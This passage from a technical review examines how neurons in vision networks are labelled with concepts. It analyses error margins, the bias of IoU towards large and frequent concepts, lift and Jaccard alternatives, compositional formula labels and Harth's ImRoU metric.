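The group had already addressed the false alarms in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), which proposed publishing each label with an error margin, the percentage of non-target images that activate the neuron. They measured this margin for activations above zero and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum. For each neuron in the earlier ADE20K network, they considered the three labels with the highest coverage and kept those for which more than 80% of target images activated the neuron.

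The margins came from Google images, so the researchers checked them on 1,050 ADE20K photographs. They paid crowd workers to add missing annotations, with five people for each batch of 30 images. They predicted that non-target photographs would activate the neurons no more often than the Google images had. The table gives the percentages for two labels.

| Label and images | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
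|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Central reservation", Google | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| "Central reservation", ADE20K | 44.9 | 34.3 | 14.9 | 3.8 |
| "Buffet", Google | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| "Buffet", ADE20K | 40.1 | 25.8 | 9.5 | 1.8 |

The higher thresholds removed most of the false alarms. For "central reservation", the strip that divides a road, the false alarm rate on Google images fell from 85.0% to 2.9%.

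The margins were less well supported. Mann–Whitney tests supported 72 of the 132 predictions (33 labels at four thresholds), with 13 at the lowest threshold and 15, 21 and 23 at the successively higher ones. "Buffet", the paper's main example, exceeded its margin at every threshold. "Central reservation" appears among the confirmed cases at the 60% threshold even though its ADE20K rate was higher than its margin.

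Dalal and colleagues then applied a second test to the 72 supported cases together and got a p-value of about 0.0000006. This result adds little evidence, because they had selected those cases for showing the difference being tested.

A more serious problem is how the researchers interpret the margin. They write that if neuron 62 exceeds 20% of its maximum, it has detected a buffet, and that this detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the share of non-buffet images that activate the neuron. The share of activations that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are, as with unit 150 and airplanes.

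Suppose that 1 image in 100 shows a buffet. At most 83.6% of buffet images can pass the 20% threshold, because the neuron doesn't activate at all on the rest. In 10,000 images, the neuron would be active on at most 84 of the 100 buffets and on about 1,225 of the 9,900 other images. About 94% of its detections would be wrong. The 12.4% figure would be correct only if slightly more than half of all images showed buffets.

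Fewer target images will also pass a higher threshold. Dalal and colleagues give the target percentage only for activations above zero, so a neuron with a 0.8% margin could be missing nearly every buffet image at a higher threshold.

Their results for groups of neurons have the same limitation but are still promising. One "skyscraper" neuron exceeded 20% of its maximum activation on 21.9% of non-target Google images. Requiring four related neurons to pass that threshold together reduced this to 0.9%. All four activated above zero on 80.6% of skyscraper images, compared with 99.4% for the single neuron.

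### Stricter tests in later studies

The group's newer work defines activity more strictly. In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) studied neurons in networks that classify music. They confirmed a label if at least half of the matching clips activated the neuron to at least 60% of its maximum. False alarms were rare under this definition. In the network for musical genres, seven of the nine confirmed neurons had none, although each percentage was based on only ten clips.

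Das and Hitzler call these thresholds heuristic. They also compare the share of neurons with validated labels across the group's studies, which ranges from 21.9% for musical genres to 45.3% for the SUN2012 photographs. The comparison is hard to interpret because the SUN2012 study required a larger share of images to activate the neuron but apparently accepted any activation above zero.

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi added a minimum effect size in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026). Their labels describe measurable properties of small image patches, such as texture. As in the earlier work, they build P from patches whose activation is at least 80% of the maximum, but they exclude patches with zero activation from N. The search again ranks expressions by accuracy. For one family of shape measurements, all 7,759 runs that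 returned an expression returned only "Thing", the class that contains everything. The researchers discarded these results before testing.

They tested the remaining labels on held-out patches. A label had to pass a Mann–Whitney test and reach 0.33 on Cliff's delta. Cliff's delta is the probability that a matching patch activates the neuron more strongly than a non-matching one, minus the probability of the reverse. Without ties, 0.33 means that the matching patch produces the stronger activation about two times in three. Of 48,013 pairs of neurons and labels, 22,332 were statistically significant, but only 13,164 (27.4% of the total) also had a large enough effect. The other 9,168 would have passed on significance alone, although the label made little difference to the neuron's activation.

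## Why overlap scores favour large and frequent concepts

A concept that covers much of a dataset shares pixels with almost any neuron mask, even an unrelated one. Large concepts therefore have an advantage on every score that rewards overlap. The advantage on recall persists however large the concept is. The advantage on IoU is smaller and disappears when the concept is much larger than the neuron mask.

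### Overlap by chance

Suppose a neuron mask covers a share a of the dataset's pixels and a concept covers a share b. The concept's size, b, depends on how many images contain the concept and how much of each image it fills. Lamps that fill 2% of every tenth image cover 0.2% of the pixels, and so does a type of scene that fills the whole of one image in 500. A score that sums pixels over the whole dataset treats the two alike, so it favours frequent concepts for the same reason that it favours large ones.

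If the neuron and the concept are unrelated, a pixel lies in both masks with probability ab. This is the chance overlap. Together the masks cover a + b − ab, so the expected IoU is approximately

chance IoU = ab / (a + b − ab).

The slope of this expression with respect to b is a² / (a + b − ab)², which is always positive. The chance IoU therefore rises as the concept grows, reaching its maximum, a, when the concept covers every pixel. Recall divides the overlap by a, so its chance level is b. Precision divides the overlap by b, so its chance level is a for every concept. The table uses a = 0.005, the mask size in Network Dissection.

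| Concept size (b) | Chance recall | Chance precision | Chance IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0046 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |

Among concepts unrelated to the neuron, the largest should score highest on both recall and IoU, but its advantage is much greater on recall. Between the first row and the last, chance recall grows by a factor of 2,000 and chance IoU by a factor of 11. Nearly all of the growth in IoU comes before the concept reaches 5% of the pixels.

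This calculation gives the 0.04 cut-off some of the justification that Freiesleben found missing. With a 0.5% mask, unrelated concepts have an average IoU of at most 0.005, an eighth of the cut-off. A particular score can exceed its average by chance, especially for a concept that occurs in few images, and the mask can cover more than 0.5% of the area of the images used to score a given category. Chance alone is still a poor explanation for an IoU above 0.04.

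Chance is harder to rule out for labels that score below the cut-off. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* that a label with a small positive IoU could be random. They applied Network Dissection to two layers of ResNet18, then scored the same labels by AUC, the probability that an image with the concept produces a higher average activation than an image without it. Guessing would score 0.5. In the last of the network's four main blocks, the chosen labels averaged an IoU of 0.058 and an AUC of 0.84. In the block before it, they averaged 0.012 and 0.55. An IoU of 0.012 is more than twice the highest chance level for a 0.5% mask, but each label was the best of a long list, which raises the score expected by chance. AUC on whole images could miss a neuron that responds only to small objects. Still, an average of 0.55 suggests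 that many of the labels in the earlier block gave almost no information about their neurons.

### When a broader label scores higher

Related concepts gain from breadth as well. Suppose a researcher widens a label so that it takes in some extra pixels, and the neuron is active on a share q of them. The active pixels were already in the union and now join the intersection. The inactive ones join the union. Comparing the new ratio with the old one shows that IoU rises whenever

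q > IoU / (1 + IoU),

which is half of the original label's F1.

Widening a label with an IoU of 0.04, the cut-off, raises its score if q, the share of added pixels on which the neuron is active, exceeds 3.8%. A researcher can therefore improve the score by adding pixels on which the neuron is inactive 24 times out of 25. The minimum q is 23% for a label with an IoU of 0.30 and almost 50% for a nearly perfect label, so neurons with poor matches are the most exposed to labels that are too broad. Recall never falls when a label becomes wider, so there is no minimum q for recall.

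### The limit on concept size

The intersection of two masks can't be larger than the smaller mask, and their union can't be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

IoU ≤ smaller mask / larger mask.

With a = 0.005, a concept cannot score above 0.04 if it covers more than 12.5% of the pixels or less than 0.02%. If a rare animal covered 0.01% of the dataset, a neuron would score at most 0.02 for it and fail the test for a detector, even if it was active on every pixel of the animal. Only a concept of the same size as the neuron mask can reach an IoU of 1.

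Concept sizes differ greatly between Broden's categories. Zhou and colleagues report that every pixel has one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of pixels. Its IoU with a neuron mask that covers 0.5% of pixels can't exceed 0.055, and to pass 0.04 it would need to cover about 74% of the neuron's active pixels. Textures and scenes fill whole images, but each one occurs in far fewer images. With 47 textures and 468 scenes, the average texture covers about 2% of the images that have texture labels, and the average scene about 0.2% of those that have scene labels. Both are well within the range of sizes that can pass. A strict threshold is therefore much harder for colours to pass than for scenes.

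The difference in size can also make a wrong label score higher than the right one. Bykov and colleagues tested Network Dissection on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each stands for a class the network was trained to recognise. The method found the right class for about 95% of these neurons in two segmentation models but for only 19% to 20% in three ImageNet classifiers.

An ImageNet output neuron gives one number per image, so its mask is made up of whole images. With the usual threshold, the mask would cover 100 of the 20,000 test images, while each class has only about 20. If all 20 images of the right class are among the 100 and the object fills half of each, the IoU is 10/100, or 0.10. A similar class with 15 images among the 100, and objects that fill 80% of each image, would score 12/104, or 0.115. The wrong class would get the higher score because its objects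 are larger. A neuron can therefore rank every image of its class first and still get the wrong label, though this is unlikely to be the whole explanation for such a low success rate.

### "Lamp" against "bedroom"

Lift is the actual overlap divided by the chance overlap. A lift of 1 means the neuron and the concept coincide as often as unrelated masks would, and a lift of 10 means they coincide ten times as often. The next example compares lift with IoU for a neuron that is active on 5,000 pixels in a dataset of 1,000,000 (a = 0.005).

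| Label | Concept pixels | Shared pixels | Expected by chance | Lift | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 2,000 | 400 | 10 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.061 |
| bedroom | 30,000 | 3,000 | 150 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.094 |

The neuron is active on a fifth of the lamp pixels and a tenth of the bedroom pixels, yet "bedroom" has the higher IoU. "Lamp" would need 600 shared pixels, a lift of 60, to match the IoU of "bedroom".

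Chance overlap accounts for very little of this. Subtracting the pixels expected by chance from both intersections leaves 390 for "lamp" and 2,850 for "bedroom", which gives IoUs of 0.059 and 0.089. "Bedroom" scores higher because it has 15 times as many pixels at half the lift, so it overlaps the neuron mask much more. At any fixed lift, IoU rises with concept size until the concept contains the whole neuron mask. For a lift of 20, that point is 5% of the pixels, ten times as much as the neuron covers. IoU can therefore favour concepts much larger than the neuron mask.

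Whether "bedroom" is a mistake depends on the purpose of the label. "Bedroom" is better for predicting where the neuron will be active, despite its many false predictions, because it accounts for 60% of the neuron's activity and "lamp" accounts for 8%. But a lamp pixel is twice as likely as a bedroom pixel to activate the neuron, which is a reason to prefer "lamp" for describing what the neuron is selective for.

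That reason is weaker than it looks from the lifts of 40 and 20. Lift compares a concept with the average pixel, and bedrooms raise that average considerably because they account for so much of this neuron's activity. The order reverses when each concept is compared with the pixels outside it. A bedroom pixel is about 48 times as likely to be active as a pixel outside bedrooms, and a lamp pixel is about 43 times as likely as a pixel outside lamps.

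The counts in the table don't show how lamps and bedrooms overlap, so they can't settle the question. A researcher would learn more by checking the neuron's activity on lamps in offices and restaurants. If it is active on those too, and mostly inactive on beds and bedroom walls, "lamp" is the better name even though its IoU is lower. If the neuron is inactive on lamps outside bedrooms, its apparent response to lamps may be a response to the rooms that contain them.

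### What a looser threshold does

The activation threshold sets a, the size of the neuron's mask, and so determines which concept sizes have an advantage. A concept can reach a score of 0.04 only if it is between 1/25 and 25 times the size of the mask. If the mask covers 0.25% of the pixels, the concept can cover at most 6.25%. If the mask covers 4%, the concept can cover anywhere from 0.16% to 100%.

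In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues tried thresholds that counted between 0.25% and 4% of activations as active. At looser thresholds, more neurons received labels for colours, textures and large regions. The 0.25% threshold detected fewer objects than the 0.5% threshold. At strict thresholds, one example neuron responded to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best label for both was "brown".

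They take this to mean that both neurons are generally sensitive to brown, but the scores alone don't establish that. The table describes an invented horse neuron in a dataset where horses cover 0.3% of the pixels and brown covers 10%.

| Neuron mask | Horse: lift | Horse: IoU | Brown: lift | Brown: IoU | Brown: chance IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80 | 0.176 | 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 4% | 20 | 0.059 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
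| 10% | 9 | 0.027 | 1.5 | 0.081 | 0.053 |

As the threshold loosens, the neuron's connection with "brown" weakens, yet the IoU for "brown" more than quadruples. An unrelated neuron would get most of that final score. "Horse" loses at the looser thresholds, even though its lift remains many times higher than that of "brown", because a concept that covers 0.3% of the pixels can't score above 0.03 against a mask that covers 10%.

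La Rosa and colleagues found a similar shift in 100 randomly chosen neurons, using labels of up to three concepts. As they lowered the threshold in steps from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, colours became more common among the labels and objects became less common. They argued, for three reasons, that larger masks favouring larger concepts does not fully explain the shift.

Loosening a neuron's threshold enlarges its mask, which then overlaps more with small concepts as well as large ones. Precision, here the fraction of the concept that the mask covers, approaches 1 sooner for small concepts, but IoU does not. Once the mask contains a small concept completely, the IoU is b/a, where b is the concept's area and a is the mask's, so loosening the threshold further lowers the IoU.

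They also observe that colours and objects have similar average areas but move in opposite directions. These areas are presumably measured only within images that contain the concept, since hundreds of kinds of object could hardly each cover as much of a dataset as one of 11 colours. How often a concept occurs matters just as much. Across Broden, the average colour appears in 59,250 images and the average object in 491, according to Zhou and colleagues' counts. If each covered the same area per image, the average colour would cover about 120 times as many pixels in total as the average object.

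Their remaining argument is much better. They also labelled the weakest activations, using ranges that held the same share of activations as the strong ones, and got a different mix of categories than for the strong ones. Masks of equal size have the same chance levels and limits, so the difference must come from the neurons. Strong activations seem to be more specific than weak ones. Mask size and activation strength probably both contribute to the shift towards colours, and loosening the threshold alone changes both at once.

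The 0.04 cut-off no longer rules out chance matches when masks are large. If a neuron's mask covers 5% of the pixels, an unrelated concept that covers about 16.7% of the pixels has an expected IoU of 0.04. If the mask covers 10%, the concept needs to cover only 6.25% to reach the same expected IoU.

The chance formula predicts the default labels of untrained networks if their neurons respond to nothing in particular. Chance alone could also produce the high scores in the weakest activation range of the trained ResNet18, including its IoU of 0.27. For that IoU, the labels would have to cover 54% of the pixels and the neuron masks 34%, which is plausible if the labels are unions of common colours and the masks cover a wide band of weak activations.

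A strict threshold avoids most of this, but a label fitted only to the top 0.5% of activations leaves out weaker activity that also affects the network's output. La Rosa and colleagues found that masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of the network's predictions. Masking the weakest of their five activation ranges changed 9.7%, and masking any one of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%.

### Size bias in image segmentation

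Segmentation researchers have known about a related bias for years. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) credits Cordts and colleagues with pointing out that IoU favours larger instances, which are individual objects such as a single car. Their remedy, instance-level IoU, weights each pixel according to the size of its instance and the average size for the class. The 2023 paper instead divides a model's predictions into instances and scores each one, so that a small car counts as much as a large one.

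To see how much computing IoU image by image would help, Wang and colleagues divided the size of the largest object in each class by the size of the smallest, first across the dataset and then within single images. This ratio was considerably lower within images, especially for classes such as sky and road that have no separate instances. The same problem appears in point clouds, which represent scenes as sets of points in three-dimensional space. In *Fine-grained Metrics for Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that some categories are more common than others and some objects contain more points than others. They conclude that the standard metrics favour both common categories and large objects.

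These corrections only partly apply to neuron labels. Each output of a segmentation model already has an assigned class, so the bias affects how much a large car counts compared with a small one. In neuron labelling, "car" also competes with "street" and "grey" for the same neuron. Giving every car equal weight would produce a fairer score for "car", but it wouldn't provide a way to compare a concept that fills its images with one that occupies a corner of them.

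### The same problem with the Jaccard index

Outside computer vision, IoU is usually called the Jaccard index, and several fields use it to measure how often two things occur together. The clearest analysis of its size bias comes from the statistical study of scientific publications, where van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data?*, separate two reasons why a pair of authors or words might often appear together. Related items appear together more often (the "similarity effect"), and frequent items appear more often with everything (the "size effect").

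To remove the size effect, they require that a score stay the same when an item's occurrences and co-occurrences grow in proportion. In the earlier example, this would mean doubling the number of lamps in the dataset while the neuron stays active on a fifth of lamp pixels. If the neuron mask remains at 5,000 pixels, "lamp" now has 4,000 pixels and shares 800 of them with the neuron. Its lift is still 40, but its IoU rises from 0.061 to 0.098 and overtakes that of "bedroom", even though the neuron is no more likely to be active on a lamp than before.

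Van Eck and Waltman recommend the association strength, which is proportional to lift. They prove that it is essentially the only measure that meets their requirements, which also include leaving the counts in proportion when all items are equally frequent. They also prove that no measure of this kind can share all the basic properties of the Jaccard index. For example, if the overlap and both masks double in a dataset of fixed size, IoU doesn't change, but lift halves because the chance overlap has quadrupled. A researcher who replaces IoU with lift also loses the guarantee that only identical masks get the maximum score, since a single active pixel, treated as its own concept, has the highest possible lift.

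The choice of measure sometimes makes little difference. Van Eck and Waltman cite an earlier comparison, based on how often papers cited 24 authors together, in which the measures correlated strongly. Lift and IoU rank pairs in the same order when all items are equally frequent, but their rankings can differ sharply when sizes vary as widely as those of colours and lamps.

Genomics offers a closer parallel to neuron labelling. Researchers mark where a feature occurs on a genome, such as where a protein binds, and look for other features that occur in the same places. *GSuite HyperBrowser*, which presents software for this work, describes a comparison of one protein's binding sites with those of a collection of others, much as Network Dissection compares one neuron with a list of concepts. It reports that a ranking by the Jaccard index appeared "severely affected" by the number of sites recorded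 for each protein, and that simulated data showed the same effect.

*Beware the Jaccard* (2020) confirms the problem on real and simulated genomes and finds that the Forbes coefficient depends less on dataset size. The Forbes coefficient is the same as lift, and *Beyond Blacklists* defines it as the size of the genome times the width of the overlap, divided by the product of the widths of the two sets being compared.

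Biologists also have ways to adjust the Jaccard index for chance. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* provides tests of whether two species live in the same places more often than chance predicts. For neuron masks, such a test would have to account for the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be active together. *Are you with me?*, a study of rearranged stretches of DNA in a wildflower, uses a centred version of the index, on which unrelated items score zero.

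Centring, which subtracts the chance IoU from each score, helps only when the chance level is high. For the invented horse neuron with a 4% mask, the centred scores are about 0.056 for "horse" and 0.031 for "brown", so the more specific label again ranks first. With a 10% mask, "brown" still scores slightly higher than "horse" after centring. For the neuron with a 0.5% mask, the centred scores are 0.089 for "bedroom" and 0.059 for "lamp", so the order doesn't change.

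Dividing by the chance overlap reverses that order, but it makes scores for small concepts unstable. *Beware the Jaccard* warns of the same problem with the Forbes coefficient on small datasets. A concept that covers 20 pixels out of 1,000,000 has an expected overlap of 0.1 pixels with a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels. If just one of the concept's pixels happens to be active, its lift is 10.

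## Labels that combine several concepts

A neuron may respond to something that no single concept in the probing dataset describes well. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a neuron that responds to sports fields in general. Network Dissection labels it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas therefore allow a label to be a logical formula that combines concepts, which they call a compositional explanation. Their formula for this neuron joins eight kinds of sports ground, from bullrings to badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings, which gives an IoU of 0.17.

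The formulas use three operators. "Pitch OR tennis court" covers the pixels that carry either concept, "water AND blue" covers the pixels that carry both, and "water AND NOT blue" covers water of any other colour.

### Building a formula

The probing images came from ADE20K, whose 1,105 concepts can form about 12 billion formulas of three different concepts. Scoring every formula would take too long, so Mu and Andreas use beam search, which follows up only the most promising candidates. It scores every single concept and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then combines each of the ten with every other concept, using each operator in turn, and keeps the ten best new formulas. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length, and the formula with the highest IoU becomes the label. As in Network Dissection, each neuron mask contains the top 0.5% of activations.

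Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with one concept per label and 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Allowing more than ten concepts added little.

They then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and their ten-concept formulas. For 88 neurons (69%), the formula was a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

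| What the concepts have in common | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related words | 50 | various kinds of tower |
| A visual pattern, but no obvious link between the words | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape (vertical rails) |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Nothing that covers all of them | 40 | |

The result depends partly on how good people are at finding patterns. If the formulas for the 28 neurons in the second row didn't count as meaningful, the share of meaningful formulas would be 47%. La Rosa and colleagues did a similar inspection with labels for all five of their activation ranges. They counted a neuron as coherent only if all five labels were related, which they warn is a subjective judgement. About 85% of neurons failed.

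For a neuron that responds to unrelated things, a list of labels may be easier to read than a formula. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes this approach with language models. It collects the texts that strongly activate a feature, groups them by meaning, and labels each group separately.

Mu and Andreas also used some formulas to predict how the network would behave, which tests the formulas in a way that IoU can't. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in a photograph blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same mistake. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, one neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody". Adding "nobody" to a sentence made the model predict a contradiction where there was none. These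 are selected examples, but they support their labels more directly than a high IoU would.

Another of their results, which they take as a sign that neurons are specialised, is weaker evidence. Of the labels of up to three concepts, 97% belonged to just one neuron, compared with 42% of the single-concept labels. But with 12 billion formulas available, two neurons could easily get different labels even if they responded to nearly the same things.

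### Why longer formulas score higher

A search that allows up to ten concepts can still return a formula with three, or a single concept, so raising the limit can't lower the best score. This also holds for beam search if it keeps the best shorter formula it has found.

In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) compared single concepts with three-concept formulas in four networks. The formula had the higher IoU for 99.8% of neurons in ResNet-18, every neuron in AlexNet and 99.95% of neurons in the other two. Because formulas score higher for almost every neuron, a higher IoU is very weak evidence that a particular neuron needed a formula.

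OR can only enlarge a label, while AND and AND NOT can only shrink it. As with any wider label, OR raises the IoU if the neuron is active on more than IoU / (1 + IoU) of the added pixels. AND and AND NOT raise it if the neuron is active on less than that share of the removed pixels. At an IoU of 0.059, the threshold is 5.6%, so adding a concept with OR can improve the formula if the neuron is active on one in 17 of the added pixels, even if the concept is unrelated to the others. At an IoU of 0.099, the threshold is 9.0%, which helps to explain why the gains shrink as formulas grow.

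Suppose a neuron's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, and ten unrelated, non-overlapping objects cover 0.05% each. The neuron is active on a tenth of each object.

| Objects joined with OR | Label size | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.053 |

The ten-object formula passes the 0.04 cut-off, although every object in it matches the neuron as poorly as the first and precision stays the same. The formula does account for more of the neuron's activity, so the higher score has some meaning, but the increase comes entirely from making the label as large as the neuron mask.

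Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In La Rosa and colleagues' results for ResNet18, using formulas of up to three concepts instead of single concepts raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08. Average recall rose only from 0.14 to 0.15, and average precision from 0.15 to 0.18. Their standard deviations changed more, falling from 0.17 to 0.10 for recall and from 0.15 to 0.10 for precision, so fewer labels had the very low recall or precision that keeps IoU low. La Rosa and colleagues attribute the higher IoU to the length of the formulas, most of which used OR.

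With more candidates, it is also more likely that one will score well by chance. With 600 independent examples, the worst-case margin from Yan and colleagues' bound rises from 0.094 for 1,000 candidates to 0.150 for 12 billion. That increase is modest for so many extra candidates, but the margin now exceeds the mean IoU of the ten-concept formulas. Testing the formulas on new images would show how much of the gain from longer formulas was due to chance.

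### Whole scenes as labels for small regions

In *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas*, Harth (2022) looked at which kinds of concept the search selects. The study covered the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using formulas of three concepts and images from ADE20K.

Harth compared the masks on the layer's own 7 × 7 grid, which has 49 cells per image, instead of enlarging the activation maps. An object counts as present in a cell if it covers at least 100 of the cell's 256 pixels, while a scene such as "bedroom" covers all 49 cells. The neuron mask consists of the top 0.5% of cells by activation.

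When the search maximised IoU, over half of the concepts in the formulas were scenes.

| Scenes in the formula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 52 | 146 | 196 | 118 |

A formula that includes one scene might still be an excellent label. "Lamp AND bedroom", for example, covers only the lamps in bedrooms. But a formula made of three scenes always covers whole images, and 118 neurons had such a formula.

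On average, those neurons were inactive on 94.7% of images, and on most of the others they were active in only a small part of the image. Since 0.5% of all cells are active, the images with any activity must have an average of about 4.6 active cells out of 49. Neurons whose formulas contained no scenes behaved almost identically, with no activity on 94.5% of images. The number of scenes in a formula therefore indicated very little about how much of an image the neuron responded to.

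Scenes can still get the highest score because the other concepts also score low. If a formula of scenes covered exactly the images on which the neuron was active, its recall would be 1 and its precision about 4.6/49, giving an IoU of 0.09. This is close to the average that Mu and Andreas found for ten-concept formulas, yet the label contains no information about where in the image the neuron is active.

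### Subtracting the overlap expected within an image

Harth's remedy is a score called ImRoU, short for "intersection minus random intersection over union". Let N be the cells in the neuron mask, M the cells in the label's mask and I the cells of one image. Before normalisation, the score is

ImRoU = Σ ( |N ∩ M ∩ I| − r × |N ∩ I| × |M ∩ I| / |I| ) / |N ∪ M|,

where the sum runs over all images. The product in the numerator is the random intersection, the overlap expected if the label covered the same number of cells in that image but in random positions. The constant r sets how much of it to subtract. Harth then divides by the highest score possible for that neuron mask, which doesn't affect the ranking of labels for a given neuron.

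For example, if the neuron is active on 14 of the 49 cells and the label covers 21, the random intersection is 14 × 21 / 49 = 6. If the actual intersection is 7 and r is 0.75, the image adds 7 − 0.75 × 6 = 2.5 to the numerator.

A scene label covers either all of an image or none of it. When it covers the image, every active cell lies inside it, and would still do so if the cells were placed at random. The actual and random intersections are therefore always equal, so with r = 1 every scene label scores zero regardless of the neuron's activations. Harth considered this undesirable and chose r = 0.75, which leaves a scene label with a quarter of its unnormalised IoU.

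In the lamp and bedroom example, "bedroom" had the higher IoU. All 3,000 of its shared pixels are expected within the images, so 750 remain when r = 0.75. Dividing by the union of 32,000 gives 0.023.

The calculation for "lamp" also assumes that lamps fill 4% of every image that contains one, and that those images contain 2,000 active pixels, or 0.002 of all pixels in the dataset. The random intersection is 4% of 2,000, or 80 pixels. Subtracting three quarters of it from the 400 shared pixels leaves 340, and dividing by the union of 6,600 gives a score of 0.052. "Lamp" now scores more than twice as high as "bedroom".

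| r | lamp | bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (IoU) | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| 0.25 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0 |

The order changes at r = 0.41. Harth gives no derivation for 0.75, and a researcher who chose 0.25 would still label this neuron "bedroom".

The penalty depends on the neuron as well as the label. If a neuron were active on every cell of some images and on no cells of the rest, the actual and random intersections would be equal for every label, including those for small objects. Every label would lose the same proportion of its IoU, so a neuron that responded to whole bedrooms would keep the label "bedroom" for any r below 1.

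ImRoU still favours frequent concepts because it calculates chance overlap separately within each image. Doubling the number of lamps, as in the earlier test of IoU, would double the active pixels in lamp images to 4,000 and raise the score for "lamp" from 0.052 to 0.083.

### What ImRoU changed

Harth also tried three extra operators. CLOSE TO restricts a concept to cells near a second concept, WITH restricts it to images that contain the second concept, and EXPAND widens a concept's area into neighbouring cells. The table shows how the metric and the operators affected the number of scenes.

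| Metric | Operators | 0 scenes | 1 scene | 2 scenes | 3 scenes | Scenes as a share of all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | standard | 52 | 146 | 196 | 118 | 58% |
| IoU | extended | 120 | 197 | 136 | 59 | 42% |
| ImRoU, r = 0.75 | standard | 331 | 153 | 23 | 5 | 14% |
| ImRoU, r = 0.75 | extended | 398 | 100 | 14 | 0 | 8% |

As Harth acknowledges, the fall from 58% to 14% is unsurprising because the metric penalises scenes by design. It doesn't show that the new labels are better. The second row is more informative because the extended operators reduced the number of scenes even under IoU, which suggests that some scenes had been used in place of relations that the standard operators couldn't express.

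A small study with two people suggests that other concepts are missing. After 40 minutes of practice, each participant predicted where two neurons would be active by drawing masks on 60 new images per neuron. Their ImRoU scores were higher than the extended search's on all four neurons, by about 27% on average. Their descriptions included "the area where you can sit and reach a table" and the front left pocket of a pool table. One participant noticed that a neuron for tables and chairs was active only on the parts within reach of a surface.

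Four neurons are too few for a general estimate, and Harth left out images with no activation. Harth also used ImRoU to measure success, so the study can't show that it is a better metric than IoU. It does show that the formulas left out patterns that people could find. Masks from segmentation models, which *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* uses, could supply some of the missing objects, though probably not the concept "within reach".

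### When to stop adding concepts

IoU can't fall as the limit on formula length rises, so researchers have to set that limit themselves. Makinwa and colleagues propose a second score, detection accuracy, to decide when a formula is long enough. It is the same as sample coverage, which takes the images that contain the label and measures the share where the neuron mask overlaps the label. La Rosa and colleagues later used the name "detection accuracy" for a score that counts pixels instead of images.

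In ResNet-18, the single concept had higher detection accuracy than the three-concept formula for 56% of neurons, and the formula had higher accuracy for 43%. As formulas grew to ten concepts, average detection accuracy generally fell while IoU rose.

Makinwa and colleagues used detection accuracy in two ways. In the first, the search took the formulas with the best IoUs and chose the one with the highest detection accuracy. This gave 438 of the 512 neurons a single concept, because the search tended to settle early on whatever the neuron detected most consistently. In the second, the search chose the formula at each length by IoU alone and stopped when adding another concept no longer improved detection accuracy. This gave 245 neurons a single concept and the rest formulas of varying lengths.

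They compared the two uses of detection accuracy by measuring the network's accuracy on images where the neuron was active and the label was present, then correlating that with detection accuracy across neurons. The correlation was 0.49 for ordinary three-concept formulas, 0.36 when detection accuracy chose the label, and 0.53 when it only stopped the search. They conclude that detection accuracy works better for stopping the search than for choosing the label. This evidence is indirect, because a label can be linked to correct predictions without accurately describing the neuron.

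The stopping rule prevents formulas from growing without limit, but it can end the search too soon. When two concepts never occur in the same image, the detection accuracy of "A OR B" is an average of their separate scores, weighted by how many images contain each concept, so it can't be higher than the better of the two.

Suppose the sports-field neuron responds to 8 of 10 bullring images and 70 of 100 tennis court images. "Bullring" has a detection accuracy of 0.80 and "bullring OR tennis court" has 0.71, so the search stops at "bullring". Yet the second label is much better, because it includes 70 more of the images that activate the neuron. Manual inspection suggests that such cases are a minority. Makinwa and colleagues judged that the single concept summed up the longer formula for 179 of the 245 neurons that kept one concept. For the other 66, longer formulas had failed to improve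 the score.

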